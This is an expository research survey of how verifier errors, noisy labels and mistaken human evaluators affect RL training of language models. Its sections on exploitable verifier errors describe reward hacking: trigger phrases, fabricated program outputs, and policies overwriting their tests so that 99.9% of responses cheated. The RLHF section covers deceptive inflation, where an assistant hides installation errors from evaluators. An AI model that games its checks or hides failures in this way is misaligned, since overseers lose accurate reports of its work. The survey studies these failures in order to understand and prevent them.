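Training a model on its own labels, without outside information, can improve it only by making better use of what it already knows. For majority voting, this means that the correct answer must already be the model's most common one on enough questions. He et al. found large differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while another 1.5B model, fine-tuned on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Larger models were not necessarily more stable, as Qwen3-4B became unstable sooner than the 1.7B version.

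The researchers propose using the time a model takes to collapse as a quick test of how much it would gain from RLVR with true answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more. The researchers say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct, and measuring that requires an answer key.

A learner can gain more from training on its own labels when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In the Countdown puzzle, the player searches for a way to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and checking the result takes only arithmetic. In a study by He and colleagues, models solved such puzzles and then judged their own solutions with a separate prompt. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, then recovered, and true performance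 rose throughout. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The model without instruction tuning learned with only one of the two checking prompts, so a task that was easy to check in principle did not guarantee learning.

The same model still does the judging in this loop, but a mistake in its search doesn't usually cause the same mistake in its arithmetic. In a majority vote, the tendency that leads the model to a wrong answer also leads it to vote for that answer.

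Checking answers with a separate program can make the errors even more independent. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the majority answer only if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of it. One model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks when trained with this method and 35.56 when trained with true answers. A few correct labels can also prevent collapse if they are for the right problems.

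The outside check doesn't have to be very accurate to help. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 25% to 39% of the answers a tool-based verifier accepted were correct. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote still beat a plain majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every answer the verifier rejected made the results worse.

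## Verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger

A verifier with a trusted answer key grades responses without relying on the model's judgment, but its error rate can still change during training. Suppose the verifier from the earlier example, which accepts any response containing a certain word, makes no other errors. At first the model answers 20% of questions correctly and uses the word in 2% of both its correct and incorrect responses. The false positive rate is then 2% and Youden's J is 0.98, so if the errors were random, training would go almost as well as with a perfect verifier. But training makes the word more common, and once 90% of both correct and incorrect responses contain it, the false positive rate is 90% and J is 0.1.

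The word may also be easier to learn than correct answers, because it works on every question even though their answers differ.

A false positive rate measured before training depends on the untrained policy as well as the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier with no answer key rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

A policy can exploit a verifier's false positives if it can learn to produce the kind of response that the verifier wrongly accepts. This requires the false positives to be systematic, as the errors of real verifiers usually are. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests mathematics checkers by rewriting the reference answer in an equivalent form, so any rejection must be an error. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers.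 One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

### The arithmetic experiments

Egashira and colleagues built known errors into a perfect verifier to see how each one affects training. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four responses per question.

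They distinguish four outcomes by how the true reward develops:

- **Ideal:** the verifier makes practically no errors, and the true reward rises as it should.
- **Delay:** the true reward rises more slowly but reaches a similar level in the end.
- **Plateau:** the true reward rises but stops at a lower level.
- **Collapse:** the true reward falls during training, sometimes almost to zero.

The table shows how often the models answered new questions correctly on the first attempt.

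| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
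| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, though OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. False positives that the model could learn to exploit made performance plateau or collapse. Three repetitions and a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

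When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every response in a group then got the same reward, so learning stopped.

The plateaus may reflect less learning than they seem to. The untrained Qwen model answers 53.3% of the questions correctly when it samples words less randomly, so much of the rise from 20.6% to 64.3% could come from more consistent output rather than better arithmetic.

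The two trigger words had such different effects because the models learned a way of answering along with each word. After "Certainly", they usually solved the problem normally. After "python", they wrote a short program and made up its output because they couldn't run it. For the sum above, which equals 79.637, one model gave −33.054. Once nearly every response contains the trigger, the verifier accepts them all and the model keeps whatever accuracy that way of answering has.

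A verifier with a lower error rate can do more damage. Removing half of the accepted range from the verifier that accepted approximate answers, so that it accepted only errors above the truth or only errors below it, reduced its errors at the start but left the models less accurate in the end, especially OLMo. A likely reason is that a one-sided range rewards the model for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

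### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from two properties of a trigger, which they measure before training. One is its initial frequency, the share of the untrained model's responses that contain it. The other is its conditional advantage, which measures whether responses with the trigger tend to be better or worse than others. If $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of response $y$ according to a perfect verifier, then

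$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

For example, if two of four responses are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones have an advantage of −1. A trigger that appears only in one of the correct responses has a conditional advantage of 1. If it appears in one correct and one wrong response, its conditional advantage is 0.

To test the idea, the researchers used three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any response containing it. Four examples show the pattern:

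| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A trigger with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, even if it was rare at first. The phrase "add the first" is part of a sound method for solving these problems, so it became more common as the model learned that method.

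When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how often the phrase appeared. The more common phrase, "Reason step by", comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was less common and disappeared as the model learned to solve the problems without it.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the result by saying that the drop in accuracy follows the product of the two measures, but the examples above don't fit that summary. The product is about −0.017 for "reason step by", −0.008 for "let me verify" and 0.033 for "to the result", but the final reward is highest for "let me verify".

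Measuring conditional advantage requires a perfect verifier, and the trainer has to know which trigger to look for. The prediction also depends on the model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so that error did no harm. But a verifier that accepted approximate answers, which had caused plateaus in the base models, made this model collapse at all but the strictest tolerance.

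### Triggers that work only some of the time

The "python" error did much less harm when the verifier made it less consistently. When the verifier accepted 80% of the wrong answers containing the word, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. When it accepted half of them, the models did not exploit the error and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends only on true rewards, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works. A better explanation may be that correct arithmetic can eventually earn more than an unreliable trigger. If the trigger works 80% of the time, a made-up program output earns about 0.8, which is more than the 0.2 the model's arithmetic earns at first but less than the 0.86 or more it can earn after training. If the trigger always works, no other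 behaviour can earn more.

Qwen's run at 80% fits this explanation. Its true reward fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps while the bias continued, and reached a level somewhat below that of clean training.

### When wrongly accepted responses take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse exploitable errors mathematically. They divide responses into correct ones ($G$), wrong ones that the verifier accepts ($H$, which they call hacks) and rejected ones ($N$). The verifier accepts every correct response and does not change during training. Let $q$ be the share of hacks among accepted responses, and let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the directions in which a change in the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of each group. Training on the verifier's reward makes $q$ grow if

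$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\|\bar s_H - \bar s_G\|^2 > 0.$$

The second term is never negative. It grows with $q$, because common hacks contribute more to each update than rare ones. The first term, which the paper calls leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses.

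In the simplest case, the model has a separate parameter for each group. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so hacks become more common relative to correct responses only if they already make up more than half of accepted responses. In a neural network the groups share parameters, which can change this threshold. In one of the paper's simulations, $q$ started at 0.3 and grew. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the verifier's reward kept rising. When $q$ started at 0.1, accuracy and reward both improved.

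These two terms help explain the results with three-word triggers. A more frequent trigger means a larger $q$. A trigger with a positive conditional advantage is common among correct responses, so learning to answer correctly also makes the trigger more frequent.

The simplest case doesn't fully explain why hacks became dominant. OLMo answered about 16% of questions correctly before training, and even if every response with "reason step by" had been wrong, hacks would have made up only 44% of the accepted responses. Shared parameters must therefore have helped them spread.

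Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The setting favoured exploitation because the researchers had first trained the model on equal numbers of correct responses and hacks.

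Such a failure can't be detected from the training record alone, because the prompts, responses, rewards and updates would have been the same if every accepted response had been correct. As with the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues, telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the record.

### Why false negatives mostly delay learning

A verifier whose only errors are false negatives never rewards a wrong answer. If it rejects correct answers in one format, the model can learn to earn rewards by writing correct answers in another.

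Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the verifier rejected every response in English. The false negative rate was close to 100% at first, but it fell quickly. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

A model can learn from a verifier only if it can find a response that the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects every response on a subject, the model learns nothing from questions on that subject.

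False negatives in real verifiers can also keep a model's accuracy lower, even with longer training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based mathematics checkers rejected on average 14% of the correct responses from a strong model. The rate was higher for stronger models and harder datasets, partly because the answers are more complex. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks when trained with a rule-based checker, and 57.3% when a small language model rechecked the responses the checker had rejected. Longer training did not close the gap.

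### Leaky unit tests

Some systematic false positives did little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. One group earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task, while the other had to pass about a hundred additional tests per task instead. Zhang registered the main hypotheses and the analysis in advance and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

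After 400 steps, the models trained with the original tests had earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the others but were 0.20 points less accurate on new tasks. The 95% upper limit on this difference in accuracy was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable.

An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests found that about 48% were actually incorrect. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

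The models did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other model families. The wrong outputs that training rewarded were of the same kinds that the untrained models already produced.

The result probably differs from the "python" experiment because each mistake worked on only one task. A program that passes three list-sorting tests by luck does not help with the next problem, whereas a trigger word works on every task. Because the errors were tied to particular tasks, they were also predictable. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured the share that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among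 the programs that training later rewarded.

The small loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears, because these models' accuracy on new MBPP tasks rose by only 2.3 to 2.9 points during training. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a quarter of that gain. The models also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or longer programs might make a general way of passing weak tests possible.

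### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

An answer key can contain the same mistakes the model tends to make, for example if a similar model wrote it. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose labels were the model's own wrong answers.

Zhu and Kang began with a dataset from Shao and colleagues, who had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong labels came within five points of one trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not recognised an equivalent form. They removed these problems and repeated the training with different shares of wrong labels.

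The loss of accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over several benchmarks. No share of wrong labels was harmless. A model trained with only wrong labels did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. It was also less likely than the untrained model to find a correct answer in several attempts.

The average reward was 149% higher when the model trained on wrong labels than when it trained on correct ones. The model already tended to give the wrong answers used as labels, so it had little to learn. Training then made it more certain of those answers, much as rewarding the majority-vote answer does.

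Still, the model did not collapse. When every label is wrong, the verifier rejects all correct answers and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative on every question and the theory of random errors predicts a steady decline. The model may have avoided this partly because a wrong answer to one problem does not help with another, while better formatting helps with all of them. Completely random labels, which the model could hardly ever match, did more harm, pushing accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

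Human errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected mistakes in 62% of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected set.

### Verifiers and judges exploited in training

In the arithmetic experiments, the researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier. Policies have also found unintended verifier errors, and the table gives examples from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

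| Verifier | What the policy learned to produce | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | A stock opening phrase | 94.26% of outputs consisted of the phrase |
| Language model judge giving yes-or-no verdicts | Mostly empty responses | 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed |
| Logic checker | A list of answers in place of a general rule | True reward stalled after about 250 steps |
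| Tests that the policy could overwrite | Altered tests | 99.9% of responses cheated and 1.2% solved the problem |

The survey also describes a small model trained on the scores of a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. The small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

Models can also exploit verifiers that are not language models, such as a logic checker. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), the task was to find a rule that explains labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the response gave the right labels. Training with this checker led models to list the labels one by one instead. A stricter checker, which also tested the response on logically equivalent versions of the task, removed the shortcut.

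A more accurate verifier isn't necessarily harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to recheck responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed set of these responses, fine-tuning raised the share of correct ones it recognised from 49% to 62% and made the responses it accepted more likely to be correct. But when they used it in training, the policy learned to exploit it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifier's rewards diverged from those of a stronger judge after about 450 steps. The policy's best average score was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the verifier before fine-tuning. A verifier that gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning did not have this problem.

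Whether a policy learns to exploit a verifier error also depends on its earlier training. In one study in the survey, researchers fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by altering the tests. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. Presumably, the examples had made the two Qwen models cheat often enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce it.

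### Structure and rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The controlled experiments support this well. Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers reduced Qwen's final accuracy by about three points, while a single trigger word reduced it to almost zero. Removing half of an accepted range lowered the error rate but made the outcome worse.

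The rate still matters among errors of the same kind. The "python" trigger did no harm at 50% but severe damage at 100%, and wrong labels did steadily more harm as their number grew. The survey also cites a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The structure of the errors does not fully determine the outcome, since even random flips made Llama-3.1-8B collapse.

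The survey's categories are less clear than its conclusion suggests. It lists wrong labels that match the model's mistakes among the errors a policy cannot exploit, yet Zhu and Kang's model earned far more reward from them than from correct labels, although it couldn't apply the same wrong answer to other questions. The categories also risk being circular if researchers call an error exploitable only after a policy has exploited it. Initial frequency and conditional advantage avoid this problem because researchers can measure them beforehand, but so far the evidence for them comes mainly from one arithmetic task.

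Gupta and Joshi describe the evidence as narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several important results rest on a single random seed. The focus on Qwen could bias the conclusions, since both models that learned to cheat from a few examples were Qwen models, while Llama resisted.

The survey also names the lack of a theory of exploitable errors as the largest gap in the field. Moya and colleagues' condition partly fills this gap, but it applies to exact updates on the average reward, whereas GRPO works with small samples and rescales the rewards in each group. The condition also describes only the current direction of change, so a trainer cannot use it to predict before training whether a policy will eventually find an error.

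## Preference feedback from mistaken evaluators

In RLHF, a reward model trained on people's judgements replaces the verifier, and a policy can exploit its errors much as it exploits a verifier's. But a reward model can also be wrong because it accurately learned mistaken judgements.

### How a mistake enters the reward

The standard way to turn evaluators' choices between two responses into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that an evaluator prefers response $y_0$ to response $y_1$ with probability

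$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_0) - r(y_1))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Developers train the reward model to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. With enough data, the difference between two rewards then equals the log-odds of the preference. A response that wins 80% of its comparisons with another gets a reward higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

Occasional random slips shrink the better answer's lead in reward without reversing it, but a mistake that evaluators share can change the ranking. Suppose evaluators take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy and prefer a confident answer to an equally accurate hesitant one 70% of the time. Confidence then adds 0.85 to the reward. If they prefer an accurate answer to an equally confident inaccurate one 65% of the time, accuracy adds only 0.62. Assuming the two effects add up, a confident wrong answer gets a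 higher reward than a hesitant right one. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, and neither do methods that tolerate a limited number of corrupted preferences, because the mistake affects new comparisons at the same rate as old ones.

### Evaluators who see only part of the behaviour

Evaluators may also judge well but lack information. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that installs software while evaluators read only its log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a package, evaluators can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation.

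Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, skipping the package 0, a failure that appears in the log −1, and a hidden failure −2, because nobody knows to fix it. Installation succeeds 60% of the time, and a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. An evaluator who sees a log that doesn't mention the package assigns a 25% chance to a hidden failure, and so values that log at −0.5.

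| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −0.5 |
| Installs it and logs any errors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Installs it and hides any errors | −0.2 | 0.4 |

RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, although this is worse than doing nothing. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy gets a better evaluation by making evaluators overestimate it more. The term does not imply intent to deceive. If the evaluator thought a hidden failure was more than 50% likely, a silent log would look worse than an error message, and hiding errors would no longer improve the evaluation.

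Too much suspicion causes a different problem, overjustification, in which a policy gives up true reward to stop evaluators from underestimating its performance. Suppose another package installs silently unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which produces a long log that the evaluator dislikes. A silent success is worth 1, a success with a long log 0.7, and skipping the package 0. An evaluator who thinks that half of all silent logs mean the assistant skipped the package values a silent log at 0.5, so the assistant learns to produce the long log and loses 0.3 in true reward.

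Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, provided that the same state always looks the same to the evaluator. Let $J$ be a policy's average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average return as evaluators judge it. If $E^+$ is their average overestimate and $E^-$ their average underestimate, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

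With unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. If this policy has a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher, so its overestimate is larger or its underestimate is smaller.

The result depends on the evaluators not knowing the policy. Evaluators who knew exactly how often the assistant hid errors, and who reasoned perfectly, would judge its average performance correctly even without reading the log.

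### When the true reward can be inferred

Developers who know what evaluators believe can try to correct for mistaken beliefs. Let $G$ list the true return of every possible course of events, and let the matrix $B$ contain the probability that an evaluator assigns to each course of events after each observation. With unlimited comparisons, developers can learn $BG$, the returns that evaluators expect, up to a constant. If some change $G'$ in the returns satisfies $BG' = 0$, feedback cannot distinguish $G$ from $G + G'$, because both produce the same preferences. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the set of such changes that some reward function could produce. If this set contains only zero, the preferences determine the true returns up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

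In the example with hidden errors, some ambiguity remains. A successful installation looks the same with and without error suppression, so a learner can infer only an average of the two values from preferences. It could assign a very high value to success with suppression and a correspondingly low one to success without it, and so still learn to hide errors. In the example with detailed logging, the requirement that the total return be a sum of rewards for individual states removes all ambiguity.

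Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these examples, using simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while RLHF that allowed for the evaluators' beliefs found it in three of the four. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attribute the success to luck. They also prove that without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

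However, people don't assign probabilities to every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead represents a belief as a list of how strongly the evaluator thinks each relevant feature is present. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball.

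Suppose holding the ball is worth 10 and being near it is worth 1. An evaluator who mistakes a hovering hand for a grasping one scores the video 11. A learner that knows about this mistake can attribute the 11 to holding and nearness together. If the evaluator gives 1 to another video in which they believe the hand is only near the ball, the learner can work out both values and correct the first video's score to 1. This can work even if the evaluator is wrong about every video, as long as the learner knows what the evaluator believes and those beliefs vary enough to separate the features. If the evaluator always believed that a hand near the ball was holding it, the learner would know only that the two features together were worth 11. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no such ambiguity.

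In practice, developers don't have a full list of the features people care about. Lang and Forré prove that a more general model can replace an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback consistent with those beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large neural networks, but have not tested this.

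A learner can't work out an evaluator's beliefs from the same feedback it uses to learn their preferences, unless it makes further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that it needs such assumptions to separate what people want from how they reason. For example, someone who rejects a short route may dislike short routes or may believe that this one is dangerous.

### Experiments on mistaken beliefs and biased choices

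In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 211 participants to test whether such beliefs affect feedback. An elf had to cross a grid to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the holes. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they could not learn from the results.

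Participants chose between two routes, corrected a planned route, and placed obstacles to make the elf replan. Those who had read that the ground was slippery favoured longer routes away from the holes. The difference was about one standard deviation, whether the map showed grass or ice. Participants' ratings of the risk of slipping accounted for 0.59 standard deviations of this difference on grass and 0.33 on ice. The rest may have arisen because one rating question did not fully capture their beliefs, or because some participants simply did what they thought the instructions implied.

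The researchers found no significant difference between the three types of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not remove the error. They didn't train a reward model, but one built on the assumption that everyone knew the true conditions could encode a fear of slipping as a preference for long routes. The instructions were unusually explicit, and most participants were students. Seeing the elf walk might correct false beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious evaluator may never let it take the route that would show that the ground is safe.

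Many reward-learning methods treat mistakes as noise. They multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a "rationality" coefficient $\beta$, which is high for people who rarely choose the worse option. Suppose someone mistakenly chooses an option worth 1 less than the alternative. With $\beta = 1$, this choice is 2.7 times as likely under a reward function with the two values swapped as under the true one. With $\beta = 10$, it is about 22,000 times as likely, so one mistake can almost rule out the true reward function.

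Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found in simulated navigation tasks that overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. They then fitted $\beta$ to feedback that simulated people gave about known rewards. With demonstrations as feedback, this reduced regret when the people were short-sighted or gave too much weight to extreme moments, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where fitting helped, a learner given the exact bias often did much better.

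Over-optimism about outcomes is a false belief about the environment, like the beliefs in the elf experiment. A lower $\beta$ makes a learner less certain of what it infers from feedback, but gives no information about which way the feedback is wrong. Ghosal and colleagues also studied seven real people. Fitting $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give, but made little difference for comparisons, where people rarely chose wrongly.

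### How a small preference compounds

A slight bias can become a strong habit if developers repeatedly collect preferences and retrain the model. Suppose responses with a certain trait win 55% of comparisons against equally good responses without it. The trait then adds ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, to the reward. If each round of training raises the log-odds of producing the trait by this amount, its share $p_k$ after $k$ rounds satisfies

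$$\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 0.20\,k.$$

A trait that starts in 10% of responses reaches 50% after 11 rounds and 90% after 22. If it won only 51% of comparisons, it would need 55 rounds to reach 50%.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Evaluators prefer the trait equally strongly in every round, however common it becomes.
- The reward model learns this preference exactly, and the trait is unrelated to anything else that affects the reward.
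- Each round starts from the previous round's model, and a KL penalty with a weight of 1 keeps the new model near that one.
- Training reaches the best policy for this combination of reward and penalty.

The penalty affects the trait's growth most. If its weight were 0.1, the log-odds would rise by 2.0 per round, and the trait's share would reach 45% after one round and 86% after two. If the penalty were always measured against the original model, the share would rise from 10% to 12% and stay there. Growth would also be slower if developers trained the model to imitate the winners of comparisons between two of its own responses. The log-odds would then rise by about 0.10 per round, and the trait would take about twice as long to spread.

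If evaluators stopped favouring the trait after 22 rounds, its share would stay at 90%, because neutral feedback would neither raise nor lower it. To bring the share back to 10% under the same assumptions, evaluators would have to prefer responses without the trait 55% of the time for another 22 rounds.

### Alignment tampering

A trait can also spread when evaluators do not like it, if it tends to appear in better responses. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, use the name of their paper for cases in which a model influences its own preference data in this way:

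1. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the good ones usually have the trait.
2. Evaluators choose the good responses, and with them the trait.
3. The reward model learns which responses won but not why, so it rewards the trait as well as the quality.
4. Training on this reward makes both more common.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a helpful response that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor, often harmful response that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41.2% of pairs, only the better response mentioned AI, and in 0.12%, only the worse one did. When 20 people judged responses to about 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

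When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave a higher reward to the one with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs.

The researchers used this reward model for PPO and for best-of-N sampling, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They also tried DPO, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. The table shows the share of responses that mentioned AI.

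| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPO or DPO | 19.4% | about 100% |
| Best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, keyword linked to quality on all prompts | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Best of 16, weak link to quality | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| PPO on an ordinary Qwen3-4B, using the biased preferences | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| PPO on an ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, using the biased preferences | 11.0% | 15.0% |

Selection alone could explain much of the rise in the third row. If every good response contained the keyword and the reward model always picked one when it was available, the best of two responses would contain the keyword 1 − 0.546² = 70% of the time, and the best of four 91%. The actual figures were 65% and 82%. When the researchers made responses with and without the keyword about equally good, best-of-N sampling no longer increased the keyword's share.

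Four external reward models all scored responses without "AI" higher when the content was similar, but best-of-N sampling with them still increased the keyword's share because the responses containing it were better. By contrast, the policies in the last two rows of the table had no built-in link between the keyword and quality, so the biased preferences alone caused the increase. Hahm and colleagues also found increases in best-of-N tests with nine other traits, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and the model's attempts to avoid being turned off.

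They tried three reward-modelling methods designed to resist such errors. InfoRM, which is meant to discard information irrelevant to preferences, limited the share of responses containing the keyword to 59% during PPO. RRM, which adds artificial comparisons to break accidental associations, limited it to 67%. But the resulting policies won at most 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model, respectively. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the win rate exceeded 90%, but the keyword appeared in every response.

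Repeating RLHF with new preferences worked only partly. By the fifth round, both responses in most pairs contained the keyword, so it was less strongly associated with winning. The share of responses containing it then grew more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly. Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect tampering by looking for separate clusters of high-reward and low-reward responses. This gave a visible signal, but only 44% of the prompts it flagged contained the trigger phrase.

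The trade-off between quality and bias comes partly from the setup, because the starting model rarely gave a good answer without the keyword. Training a reward model on good responses without the keyword, perhaps from another model, might let it distinguish quality from the keyword. The researchers had pairs of responses with and without the keyword, matched for content, but used them to test reward models rather than train them. They also leave open whether ordinary training links quality to an unwanted trait strongly enough to cause this trade-off without deliberate preparation.

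### Overoptimisation and fresh preferences

A reward model can also be wrong even when every evaluator is right, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. Training a policy to maximise its reward favours responses that the reward model overrates, much as Q-learning favours actions whose values it overestimates. As the policy changes, it also produces responses unlike those in the comparisons, and the reward model's errors on these are often larger. True performance may rise at first and later fall while the reward keeps rising, which is called reward-model overoptimisation.

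In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it by replacing human evaluators with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models and then optimised policies against those. With $d$ as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, they found that the change in gold score under best-of-N sampling closely followed

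$$d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is neither the rationality coefficient nor the penalty weight). The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

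Developers often collect new preferences on the latest policy's responses, fit a new reward model and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences, using 1,000 prompts per round.

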